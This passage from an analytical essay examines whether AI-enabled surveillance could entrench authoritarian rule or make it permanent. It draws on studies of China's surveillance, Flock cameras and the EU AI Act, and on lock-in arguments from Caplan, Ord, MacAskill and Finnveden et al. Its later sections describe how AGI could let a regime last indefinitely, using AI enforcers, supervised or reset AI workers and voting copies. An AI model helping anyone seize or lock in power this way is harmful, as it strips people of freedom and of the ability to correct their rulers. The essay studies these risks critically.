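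Three conditions made this easier than dismantling a mature surveillance system would be. Opponents could gain control of the ministry that ran the register by winning an election. So few people had cards that no bank, employer or hospital depended on them. The data were in a known place, so officials could destroy them instead of promising not to look at them.

The repeal was also incomplete, because the government continued to issue biometric permits to many foreign residents, who had less political influence than British citizens. In September 2025, another Labour government announced a new digital identity scheme. Destroying a register cannot prevent a later government from starting again.

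This is good evidence that democracies can reverse a system early, but weaker evidence that they could reverse one after 20 years. By then, employers might rely on the system and police might have forgotten how to investigate without it. A government could try to keep reversal possible by giving the law an expiry date and preventing other services from using the system.

### Number-plate cameras in the United States

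American police forces bought Flock's number-plate cameras mainly to find stolen cars and criminal suspects. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local officers had also used the network for immigration enforcement. Its reporters counted more than 4,000 searches that officers had made for federal agencies or that appeared to concern immigration. The federal immigration agency had no contract with Flock at the time, but its agents could ask a local officer to run a search as a favour.

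A sheriff's office in Texas used the same network to search cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The office said it was worried about her safety. Illinois bans sharing license plate data to enforce abortion or immigration laws, but its cameras were connected to a network whose users worked under different rules.

Reporters found the immigration searches because the system prompted officers to give a reason for each search and logged their answers, and a police department in Illinois released the log under a public records law. This supports the case for audits, but a simple audit is easy to defeat, since an officer who typed "investigation" instead of "immigration" would have been much harder to catch.

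After the reports, Flock suspended its pilot programmes with federal agencies, and several cities ended their contracts. These cities could act on their own because each had bought its own cameras. But cancelling a contract protects drivers only on that city's roads, and a resident who drives to the next town may be monitored again. Separate ownership makes it easier for a city to leave the network but does not necessarily stop the network from growing.

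### Laws with exceptions

The European Union has tried to set limits before such systems become widespread. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including live face recognition by police in public places. The face recognition ban has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, for locating suspects in certain serious crimes, and for preventing an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.

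A country can use an exception only if its law allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete what they collected. They may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, which would rule out a general search for unknown attackers.

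The Act also bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. That would prevent police from using such systems for the cruder forms of preemptive detention, which are based more on a person's character than on their actions.

But the freedom tag's main function might fall outside the ban on live face recognition. Software that detects hands assembling a weapon does not need to identify anybody, and after an alert, the tag's serial number is enough to find the wearer. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and a government that built a system to prevent mass destruction would almost certainly claim this exemption.

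A legal ban still has some value, because officials who want to get around it must persuade a court, change the law in public, or break it. Each of these takes time and leaves evidence.

### When suppliers refuse

Companies can also limit surveillance by refusing to supply the technology. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until a national law governed its use. Police continued to buy from other companies, such as Clearview AI.

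A refusal has more effect when the supplier runs part of the system and can switch that part off. In August 2025, the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of a vast number of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, disabled some of the unit's services in September. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

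If only two or three companies could provide the necessary AI, their joint refusal might delay a government for years. But a government can compel them by law, build its own system, or use an AI model that anyone can download. Relying on companies to refuse would also give unelected executives a power they might use to protect their profits instead of the public.

A supplier must also know what its customer is doing. Microsoft said that it had not looked at the unit's recordings during its inquiry, out of respect for its customers' privacy, and it thanked the *Guardian* for information that it could not have obtained itself. Encryption would make misuse even harder to detect, because a company that cannot see the recordings or the list of acts being monitored will not know when a search for weapons has become a search for protesters.

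## Whether surveillance entrenches authoritarian rule

If a government does turn a search for weapons into a search for protesters, it may become harder to remove. Surveillance could help entrench it in four ways:

- It can identify opponents, so the police know whom to arrest.
- It can stop opponents from organizing, because the police learn about a protest or a new party while people are still planning it.
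- It can make people censor themselves, even when nobody is listening.
- It can reduce the number of people whose cooperation repression requires, which leaves fewer officers and informers in a position to refuse.

A system like the freedom tag could do all four. The best evidence on arrests and protests comes from China, where local authorities introduced surveillance systems at different times, so researchers can compare places with and without them.

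### Identifying opponents

People who hate a dictator usually pretend otherwise. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) divides them into radicals, who organize protests, and moderates, who might join in. A dictator who cannot tell them apart has to buy off the moderates with benefits for everyone, such as welfare and schools. If he can find the radicals, jailing them is cheaper. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare.

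Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project. Its first phase gave the police population databases, internet monitoring, and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. By 2005, about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) had finished this phase and about 280 had not. Once their system was finished, counties spent 11.6 per cent more on public security than the comparison with other counties would predict. A second method, which allows for the possibility that more repressive counties finished sooner, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

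The next phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. From 2006 to 2017, the cameras led to about 0.1 extra political prisoners per county per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Across all the pilot counties, that is about 66 more recorded prisoners a year. The records probably miss many cases, but even a small number of arrests could matter if the people arrested would have organized everyone else. Public services also suffered, with measures such as hospital beds and farm output between 2.4 and 12 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

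By 2017, the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have jailed most dissidents, in which case the cameras had worked, or that people had learned to hide, in which case the cameras were losing their effect. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the government intended the pilots as demonstrations.

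### Stopping people from organizing

Suppose surveillance has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each member of a plot, and detecting one member exposes the whole group. A lone attacker would escape 80 per cent of the time. If the chances are independent, a group of 20 people organizing a protest would escape only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). A system that misses far too many lone attackers to prevent mass destruction could therefore still detect enough opposition groups to protect a dictator.

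In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether face recognition reduces unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because places with more unrest also buy more of it.

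The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether people in a given prefecture will protest too. Weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in these purchases cut this effect by about a quarter, or by at least half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras.

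Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that places were calmer simply because they were richer or better governed. But the estimate is imprecise, and we calculate from its standard error that the true reduction from face recognition could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Reported unrest can also fall while anger at the government grows.

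The pattern extends beyond China. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that dictatorships relying more on digital repression face a lower risk of protest. Their measure also includes censorship, internet shutdowns and online misinformation, so surveillance may account for only part of the difference.

Technology helps protesters as well. In 2011, social media helped bring down long-serving dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses game theory to model both effects when a government tries to repress opponents in advance, and suggests that technology may strengthen authoritarian control overall. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but governments have adapted since 2011.

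### Self-censorship and mistrust

In June 2013, newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about NSA surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after that month. Views had been rising, but they suddenly fell by about a fifth and then kept declining. The surveillance was already under way before the drop, but people had only just learned about it.

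Changes in the news may explain part of this decline, and most of the readers lived in democracies. People in a dictatorship have more to fear, but many were already cautious before the cameras arrived, so it is harder to measure how much caution the cameras added.

Secret surveillance can identify opponents, but it cannot frighten people who do not know about it. A government may therefore gain by exaggerating what it can see. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff". They want democratic activists to challenge the bluff, partly by making the algorithms less mysterious. This is good advice only where the government is bluffing, because if the system works, people who stop being careful may go to prison.

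Human informers can do damage that outlasts the government they worked for. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared areas of East Germany on either side of internal borders where the density of Stasi informers differed for administrative reasons. After reunification, people in the areas with more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

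People who mistrust their friends will find it harder to organize against a government. But the study measures life after the regime ended, so it does not show that the spies kept the regime in power longer. Cameras may also damage trust less than informers do, because informers pose as friends.

### Fewer people who can refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting, but nobody ordered them to fire. The government had enough information from Stasi informers throughout the city, but it lacked people prepared to start a massacre, and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to step in. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

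Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocracies today are restrained by their need for people to carry out orders, because there are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. AI could remove this restraint, since it would have no such limits. He imagines armed drones following every citizen, and software that reads everyone's messages and lists the people who disagree with the government, even if they have never said so. He thinks the use of AI to seize or hold power probably deserves substantially more worry than its use by individual attackers.

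USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) argues that surveillance technology gives protest movements fewer opportunities to persuade people who serve the regime to change sides, which is one way for a movement to win.

Surveillance technology could save dictatorships a lot of labour. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, though other counts range from one in 80 to one in 160. At one in 66, China would need about 21 million spies. Most dictatorships could never recruit, train and keep the loyalty of a force that size.

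So far, though, machines have mostly helped human officers instead of replacing them. Officers still have to arrest the dissidents that software finds and guard the prisons. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. But Xu found that surveillance raised spending on security, and Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships use digital repression as a complement to torture and imprisonment.

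Amodei's warning is therefore a forecast that depends on AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he thought in January 2026 could be one or two years away or considerably further. Even then, a dictator would need somebody to run the machines. Dictators have often kept several rival security forces so that no single commander could overthrow them. If a handful of people could operate a drone army, a group that small could also take it over. Amodei calls today's AI systems unpredictable and difficult to control, which would be a problem for a dictator too. If a ruler lost control of the system of repression, the system could still remain in place.

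### The calibration dilemma

Using software to predict who will oppose a government involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed targets as searching for attackers, but here both errors can threaten the government's survival. If the government sets a low threshold for suspicion, it punishes many innocent people, who may turn against it. A high threshold avoids this backlash but misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that more data and better engineering will not eliminate it.

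We can illustrate it with an imaginary city of ten million people, 10,000 of whom are serious opponents. Software gives everyone a risk score. Opponents score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The example assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve, with averages three standard deviations apart for the ordinary software and five for the better software:

| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Opponents missed by ordinary software | Opponents missed by better software |
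|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 227,000 | 1,587 | 13 |
| Medium | 13,500 | 5,000 | 228 |
| High | 316 | 8,413 | 1,587 |

With the ordinary software, the government has to choose between flagging one resident in 44 and missing a large share of its opponents. The better software still makes both kinds of mistake, but at the medium threshold it catches almost 98 per cent of opponents and flags about one innocent person in 740. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the government must still trade one kind of mistake against the other, but they do not show that the mistakes will stay common enough to threaten it.

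They give three reasons to doubt that real systems will improve this much: serious threats are rare, people adapt, and officials manipulate the numbers. If opponents wear masks, write in code and move to private chats, their scores will become more like everyone else's, which would cancel some of the improvement.

According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the Chinese government alternates between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials by whether they prevent protests and petitions, so the officials target a wide range of people. When this provokes a backlash, Beijing loosens the controls, issues new guidance and tries to repair the damage with propaganda. Officials tighten the controls again at the next politically sensitive moment.

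Since March 2022, Chinese regulators have required large platforms to register details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and to update the entries when the systems change. Anastasopoulos and Lian take this requirement as evidence of continual disagreement about how much error the government can tolerate. The requirement could also be ordinary regulation by a state that tends to supervise companies.

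Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. In the protests of November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. The government made its largest relaxation of the rules on 7 December. The policy did reverse suddenly, but lockdowns confined whole districts and did not depend on predicting who was dangerous. Infections and economic damage were also pushing the government to change course.

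The government also survived. Within days of the protests, police were calling and visiting participants, some of whom believed the police had traced them through their phones. A government that concedes on an unpopular policy and then pursues the protest organizers may last longer than one that never makes concessions.

A government can also set different thresholds for different groups. The Chinese authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, most of them innocent of any violence, without provoking serious protests elsewhere in China. Fear of a backlash protects a group only if the government has reason to fear a backlash from that group or from others on its behalf.

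### What frightened people tell a ruler

An older objection is that repression leaves a ruler badly informed. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a dictator, the more reason they have to flatter him, and the less he knows about who is loyal.

Officials also hide bad news. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Chinese officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain from the countryside based on their figures, and tens of millions of people starved. But Mao remained the country's most powerful man until he died in 1976, which shows that a ruler can keep power even when bad information ruins the country.

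Digital surveillance gives a ruler new ways to learn what citizens think. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* cites research that social media can give autocrats more accurate information about their people, which they have traditionally gathered through elections. According to Frantz and colleagues, China often leaves complaints about local corruption online to monitor its officials. This works only while people feel safe enough to complain, so a government that punishes critics will see fewer honest comments.

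Better AI might reveal opinions that people never post. If it can understand ordinary conversation, it can learn a great deal about anyone who speaks freely near a microphone. People who trust nobody enough to speak freely are harder to assess. To train software to recognize disloyalty, developers need examples of people whose true loyalties they know, but they usually have arrest records instead. Software trained on those records may learn to identify people the police would suspect, whether or not those people are disloyal.

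AI may weaken the objection about frightened officials less than the one about frightened citizens. A leader could use AI to read the raw data instead of dishonest officials' reports, but the same officials buy, install and adjust the systems that collect the data. In the study by Beraja and colleagues, for example, local governments signed the police contracts. An official who wants to report fewer protests could adjust the software or record a protest as a traffic problem. Engineers might also be afraid to give the leader an AI adviser that contradicts him.

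### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies also use these systems. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems and found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the two to differ greatly. Police used data that other agencies had collected for other purposes, rules did little to deter misuse, and staff skipped the human checks that should have caught mistakes. Some systems also recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups.

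Researchers have found that central and divided control of surveillance systems carry different risks. When a leader or a security agency runs a system directly, the system often escapes formal oversight. When many police forces and companies share one, each can blame the others, so nobody is clearly responsible for abuse.

Sania and colleagues define authoritarianism as a set of practices, such as intimidating people before they have done anything, and not only as a type of government. By this definition, a democratic police force can behave in an authoritarian way even if voters can still remove the government. The researchers chose six systems that they could document from public sources in English, all already used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control. The comparison shows how such systems can weaken accountability, but not how often they do or whether any has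 helped a government stay in office.

Poland offers a more direct test. In 2019, Krzysztof Brejza ran the main opposition party's parliamentary campaign. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found that somebody had hacked his phone 33 times that year with Pegasus, spyware whose maker sells it only to governments. State television broadcast altered messages from his phone. The governing party won the election but lost power after the next one, in 2023. The new government then said Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Surveillance may have helped the old government in 2019, but the opposition could still campaign, and officials still counted the votes honestly.

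The danger would be greater if a leader could also use surveillance to weaken elections and courts. Amodei points out that democracies normally have safeguards against using soldiers and spies on their own citizens. Some of these safeguards work because many people would have to take part, and operating AI takes very few. He also thinks American law has a gap. The government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could then work out the loyalties of most citizens.

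Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate" and would support new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent abuses of AI. But he wants democracies to use AI against foreign autocracies, and he has a commercial interest in that advice because his company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. A law against using the same tools at home would depend on courts and legislatures, which a would-be autocrat attacks first.

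### Decades and centuries

Protests and arrests are only indirect evidence about how long a government will last. Frantz and colleagues studied survival directly and found that dictatorships with more digital repression lasted longer, but the relationship was small and not statistically significant. They also could not establish which caused which, since a secure dictatorship has more time and money to build surveillance.

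A study like this could easily miss a real effect. Suppose there are 80 dictatorships, and half of them have advanced surveillance that lowers their yearly chance of falling from 5 to 4 per cent. If new dictatorships replace the ones that fall, we should expect 20 falls in ten years in the half without the technology and 16 in the half with it. Chance alone often produces a difference of four. But the effect would still matter in the long run, because it would raise a dictatorship's chance of lasting 50 years from about 8 to 13 per cent.

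Dictators also face threats from insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds fell to coups by insiders, and about one in ten to a popular uprising. Frantz and colleagues argue that mass protest has since become the most frequent threat, and that digital tools also help a dictator watch his own officials. There is much less evidence on whether these tools prevent coups, because plotters and dictators both have reason to keep failed plots secret.

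The economic effects of surveillance could strengthen or weaken authoritarian rule. Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms produced about 49 per cent more software within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, some of it for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. If this continues, repression could fund the technology that makes further repression easier. But the study covers one fast-growing industry, and Lichter and colleagues found lasting economic damage in the places the Stasi watched most closely.

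Some dictatorships lasted for decades before this technology existed. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for over 70 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. China's Communist Party had been in power for more than half a century when the Golden Shield began operating in 2003. The Chinese studies show that digital surveillance can increase arrests and reduce protests for several years. This probably sometimes adds years or decades to a regime's life, although nobody has measured the effect.

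Surveillance would need a far larger effect to keep a regime in power for centuries. With a 4 per cent chance of falling each year, fewer than 2 per cent of regimes would last a century. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, nearly 60 times lower. The Golden Shield is only 23 years old, so no study of it can show whether surveillance could reduce the risk that far, or keep it there after the system's builders had died.

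## Whether authoritarian rule could become permanent

Suppose a regime has the same chance of collapsing every year. If that chance is *h*, the regime lasts *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Its median life is the time by which half of all such regimes would have fallen:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Median life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | about 1 in 600 million |
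| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.00007% | about 1 million years | 99.9% |

The regime in the bottom row is almost 30,000 times less likely to end in any one year than the regime in the top row. Halving a dictatorship's yearly risk of ending would entrench it, but stable totalitarianism, in which a regime controls nearly all of life and lasts for many centuries or indefinitely, would require a far larger reduction.

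The formula assumes a known, constant yearly risk. Suppose instead that a new regime has a 99 per cent chance of facing a yearly risk of 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance that its founders have found a way to reduce the risk to almost nothing. The average yearly risk is still about 2 per cent, and putting that average into the formula makes lasting 1,000 years look practically impossible. But the regime's chance of lasting that long is about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the founders succeeded. The long history of regimes falling is therefore only weak evidence that a new kind of regime could not last.

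A regime's risk of losing power could also decline as it gets older. The philosopher William MacAskill calls one version of this "lock-in escape velocity" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40, and so on. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each of these periods, it has a 48 per cent chance of lasting seven periods, or 1,270 years. With a constant yearly risk that gave the same 10 per cent in the first decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000. If the chance of falling started at 10 per cent and halved with each period, the regime would have an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

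No government is known to have followed this pattern for long, and the risk could instead rise if officials grow careless or the people who understood the system die. But the example shows that a regime doesn't have to start out secure enough to last a million years, as long as it keeps removing dangers faster than new ones arise.

### What has ended regimes so far

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, eds., 2008), Caplan, the economist whose argument Rafferty extended, looked at how past totalitarian regimes ended. Ordinary authoritarian governments have often been durable, but the main totalitarian ones were not. Hitler's lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died, and China moved away from totalitarianism after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or these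 ended early by luck. There are few cases to learn from, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one.

Caplan thinks past totalitarian regimes ended mostly by luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao were secure while their policies starved millions. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because the leadership had changed. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let the public hear about some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralized loyal party members. Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan argues that the Soviet leaders could have avoided this by considering only hard-liners for the top job, and that Mao could have killed Deng Xiaoping, who later opened up China's economy.

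New leaders often moderated their policies because they could compare their country with richer and freer ones, which senior officials were especially likely to have seen for themselves. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it falls behind its rivals until they can remove it at little risk.

Caplan therefore expects better surveillance to catch more dissidents without making totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, and he thinks only something like brain scanning or genetic screening would find them.

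The philosopher Toby Ord gives surveillance more weight in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours quotes in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. He describes an "enforced dystopia", in which a totalitarian state dominates the world against the wishes of its people. Hitler and Stalin showed that a regime could keep extreme control over a very large population, although it is unclear whether they wanted to rule the world or had the means to make their rule last. Ord thinks AI could make such regimes far more stable by monitoring in detail everything that happens in public, on the street and online. He adds that encrypted messages help rebels, so the balance between regimes and rebels might not change.

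Caplan may have underestimated what years of recordings could reveal about an official who had confided in even one friend. But however good the technology becomes, whoever is in charge controls the surveillance. Khrushchev and Gorbachev changed the Soviet Union after they came to power, and a leader who has changed his mind can order the monitoring to stop.

Outside interference and new ideas have also ended regimes. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman mention the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Japan had almost completely given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The printing press helped spread Protestantism. Surveillance gives a government some protection against each of these forces, but never enough by itself:

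| What can end a regime | What surveillance can do | What a permanent regime would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Internal revolt | Find and break up opposition groups | Loyal soldiers and police, or machines to replace them |
| Death of leaders | Expose some disloyal candidates | Rulers who don't die, or successors who never change course |
| Social and technical change | Slow the spread of ideas and inventions | Control of research, or such dominance that no invention matters |
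| Foreign rivals | Catch some spies and smugglers | A secure defence, or a world without free countries |

Removing only one or two of these dangers does little to prolong the regime. If each of the four has a 1 per cent chance of ending it in any given year, its median life is about 17 years. Eliminating revolt raises that to 23 years, and eliminating everything except foreign rivals raises it to 69. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would have to reduce each risk to less than 0.00002 per cent a year.

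This may also explain a finding that seems to contradict Caplan. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power before they die of old age. Stalin and Mao had already dealt with their rivals, so death was the main remaining threat to their rule.

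### How AI might preserve a regime

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could deal with all of these dangers together. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which no system in 2026 can do. They claim AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal, whether religious, democratic or tyrannical, for millions of years. Their argument has three steps.

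First, AGI could preserve information about what a regime's founders wanted. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AGI system could question the founders about thousands of difficult cases, then apply their views to cases they never considered. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

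Computers can protect such a record by keeping several copies and accepting the majority version. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point in the record before the next check. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent, and with five it is about 0.001 per cent. These figures require the copies to fail independently, so an institution would keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all. This step looks sound, but it would preserve the founders' mistakes as reliably as the rest of the record.

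The second step is to carry out the founders' intentions, which requires AI that shares their goals and keeps them over time. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find it easier than today's companies do, because it would need only human-level AI, could ban rival systems, and could test its own for as long as it liked. A close match to the founders' values might also be good enough.

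Even a loyal AI system has to keep learning about the world, which could change its goals. To guard against this, the institution could reset its AI workers often or have other systems supervise them. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, present the facts to each in a different order, and have them vote.

Voting works well against random drift. If 101 copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if they all share a flaw that misleads them in 10 per cent of cases, the majority will be wrong just as often. A fresh copy also knows nothing about the present, so whoever briefs it can influence its verdict. Finnveden and colleagues would let the copies advise on how to brief one another, which helps only if the copies are sound.

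As a last resort, the institution could forbid any line of thought that might change its values, or stop all technical and social progress. Most societies would find this absurd, but a ruler who cared only about keeping power might readily accept it. Drift in values is therefore a weaker obstacle to a tyranny than to an institution that wants to keep learning. Finnveden and colleagues still regard this step as less certain than the other two, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

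The third step, preventing disruption from outside, assumes an institution that already has far more military and economic power than anyone else. Its AI systems would do all the essential work, so a strike or a mutiny could not bring it down. It could also assign one AI system to watch each person.

Nobody could afford that at the price they quote, about $10 an hour in 2022 for hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Watching 8.2 billion people around the clock would cost about $718 trillion a year, nearly six times world output in 2026. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 570 to bring the cost down to 1 per cent of output. They report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade. If such a trend continued, the necessary fall would take between 11 and 35 years.

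They doubt an institution would have to go so far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle elsewhere in space. They also point out that any civilization threatened by such weapons would have to put resources into preventing them anyway. A worldwide monitoring system that a government built for safety would therefore already do part of what a permanent regime needs.

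Natural disasters could still end such a regime. Ord estimates the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. A regime that faced only that risk would have a median life of roughly 690,000 years. An AI-run institution could last longer by keeping copies all over the world and using energy that does not depend on sunlight, since most asteroids and volcanoes do the most harm through dust that blocks the sun. Finnveden and colleagues are more worried about hacking, because an attack that would do only local damage in a divided world might disable everything in a centralized one.

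### World government as a separate premise

Technology alone would not give anyone the dominance assumed in the third step. That dominance would also require a world government, a single superpower, or an agreement among most of the powerful states.

Caplan thinks movement towards world government is the most dangerous political development, because a global tyranny would have no competitors and could let its economy and science stagnate. It could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is much easier than working out which changes are safe. Caplan thinks the three totalitarian states in Orwell's *1984* could also be stable, because their officials would see only poverty and fear when they looked abroad. The danger to them would be secession, since a new country might become free and make the others look bad.

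Bostrom accepts that a world government could be a "single point of failure", because if the wrong people took control of it, no other government would be left to show a better way. Suppose the world has ten independent governments, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian this century. The chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. With a single world government, the chance that everyone lives under totalitarianism is 10 per cent.

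Real governments are not independent in this way, because an ideology or a war can spread across borders. The chance that all ten fall would therefore be higher than one in ten billion, though probably still much lower than 10 per cent.

A treaty on universal monitoring would need an enforcer that could overrule any state that refused to take part, even if the treaty did not formally create a world government. That enforcer would also be strong enough to stop a free country from arming itself against the others. If countries shared their monitoring records, dissidents would lose their refuges, because a government could track its exiles anywhere.

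How much this matters depends on what the treaty covers. If inspectors only checked that every country was monitoring for a short list of weapons, countries could keep their own elections, newspapers and economies. People living under a tyranny could still see that others were better off, which is the comparison Caplan relies on. They would lose that comparison if the treaty also restricted travel, publishing or research. A right to emigrate without being tracked by the old country would protect refuges, but it would also let attackers escape their own government's monitoring.

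Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that the danger was what it might become. Bostrom also suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, but Caplan thought other countries would catch up too quickly. MacAskill now thinks such dominance is fairly likely, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. These are competing forecasts, and nobody has yet seen an advance fast enough to settle the disagreement.

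Caplan worries more about the slower route. European countries have given up a good deal of sovereignty without being conquered, and other regions might copy them and eventually merge. He expects shared dangers to encourage this, and warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the justification for a world government. He wrote this 11 years before Bostrom published the vulnerable world hypothesis.

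### Other ways for power to last

MacAskill is more concerned with whether a regime's values survive than with whether the regime itself does. He describes several ways those values could persist, some of which require neither a world government nor mass surveillance.

Two countries could sign a treaty and build their armies and police forces out of AI systems designed to uphold it. Each would need to be able to inspect the other's systems, but the treaty could then hold indefinitely without a third party to enforce it. The same method might preserve either a fair peace or an agreement between two dictators to leave each other alone.

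AI might also let a ruler's regime continue after his death. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to be a close copy of himself, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with more copies. This would solve the succession problem, though copies of a man as suspicious as Stalin might not trust each other. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of one person could come into conflict because each would want things for itself.

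A government that could choose the preferences of new citizens, whether biological or digital, would have little need to monitor them and would be more secure than when it relied on surveillance. MacAskill expects that most people in such a dictatorship would support it because they would have been designed to. Rafferty's argument about brain implants leads to a similar result for people who already exist. People might also choose to lock in their own beliefs, for example to prove their loyalty to a religion or party, and then never want to undo this.

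Finally, defence might become much easier than attack. This would stop anyone from conquering the world, but it would also stop outsiders from freeing a country from its rulers. MacAskill thinks this could happen if people settled other star systems and each was easy to defend. Whoever settled a system first might then keep it for as long as they wanted.

These possibilities are more speculative than existing surveillance systems, and most depend on AGI. Some would make surveillance unnecessary, so limiting surveillance alone might not prevent permanent tyranny.

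### Reasons to doubt permanence

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the two weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce several causes of change, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by another, natural events, and the difficulty of controlling a large society. He is much less sure about competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad, and both sides could use AI.

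Karnofsky suggests that competition might end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up territory, or if defence became easy, though he does not claim that any of these will happen. He also describes a future in which competition continues but always favours the most aggressive and hard-working beings. No government would be permanent in that world, but the kind of society that won might be quite predictable.

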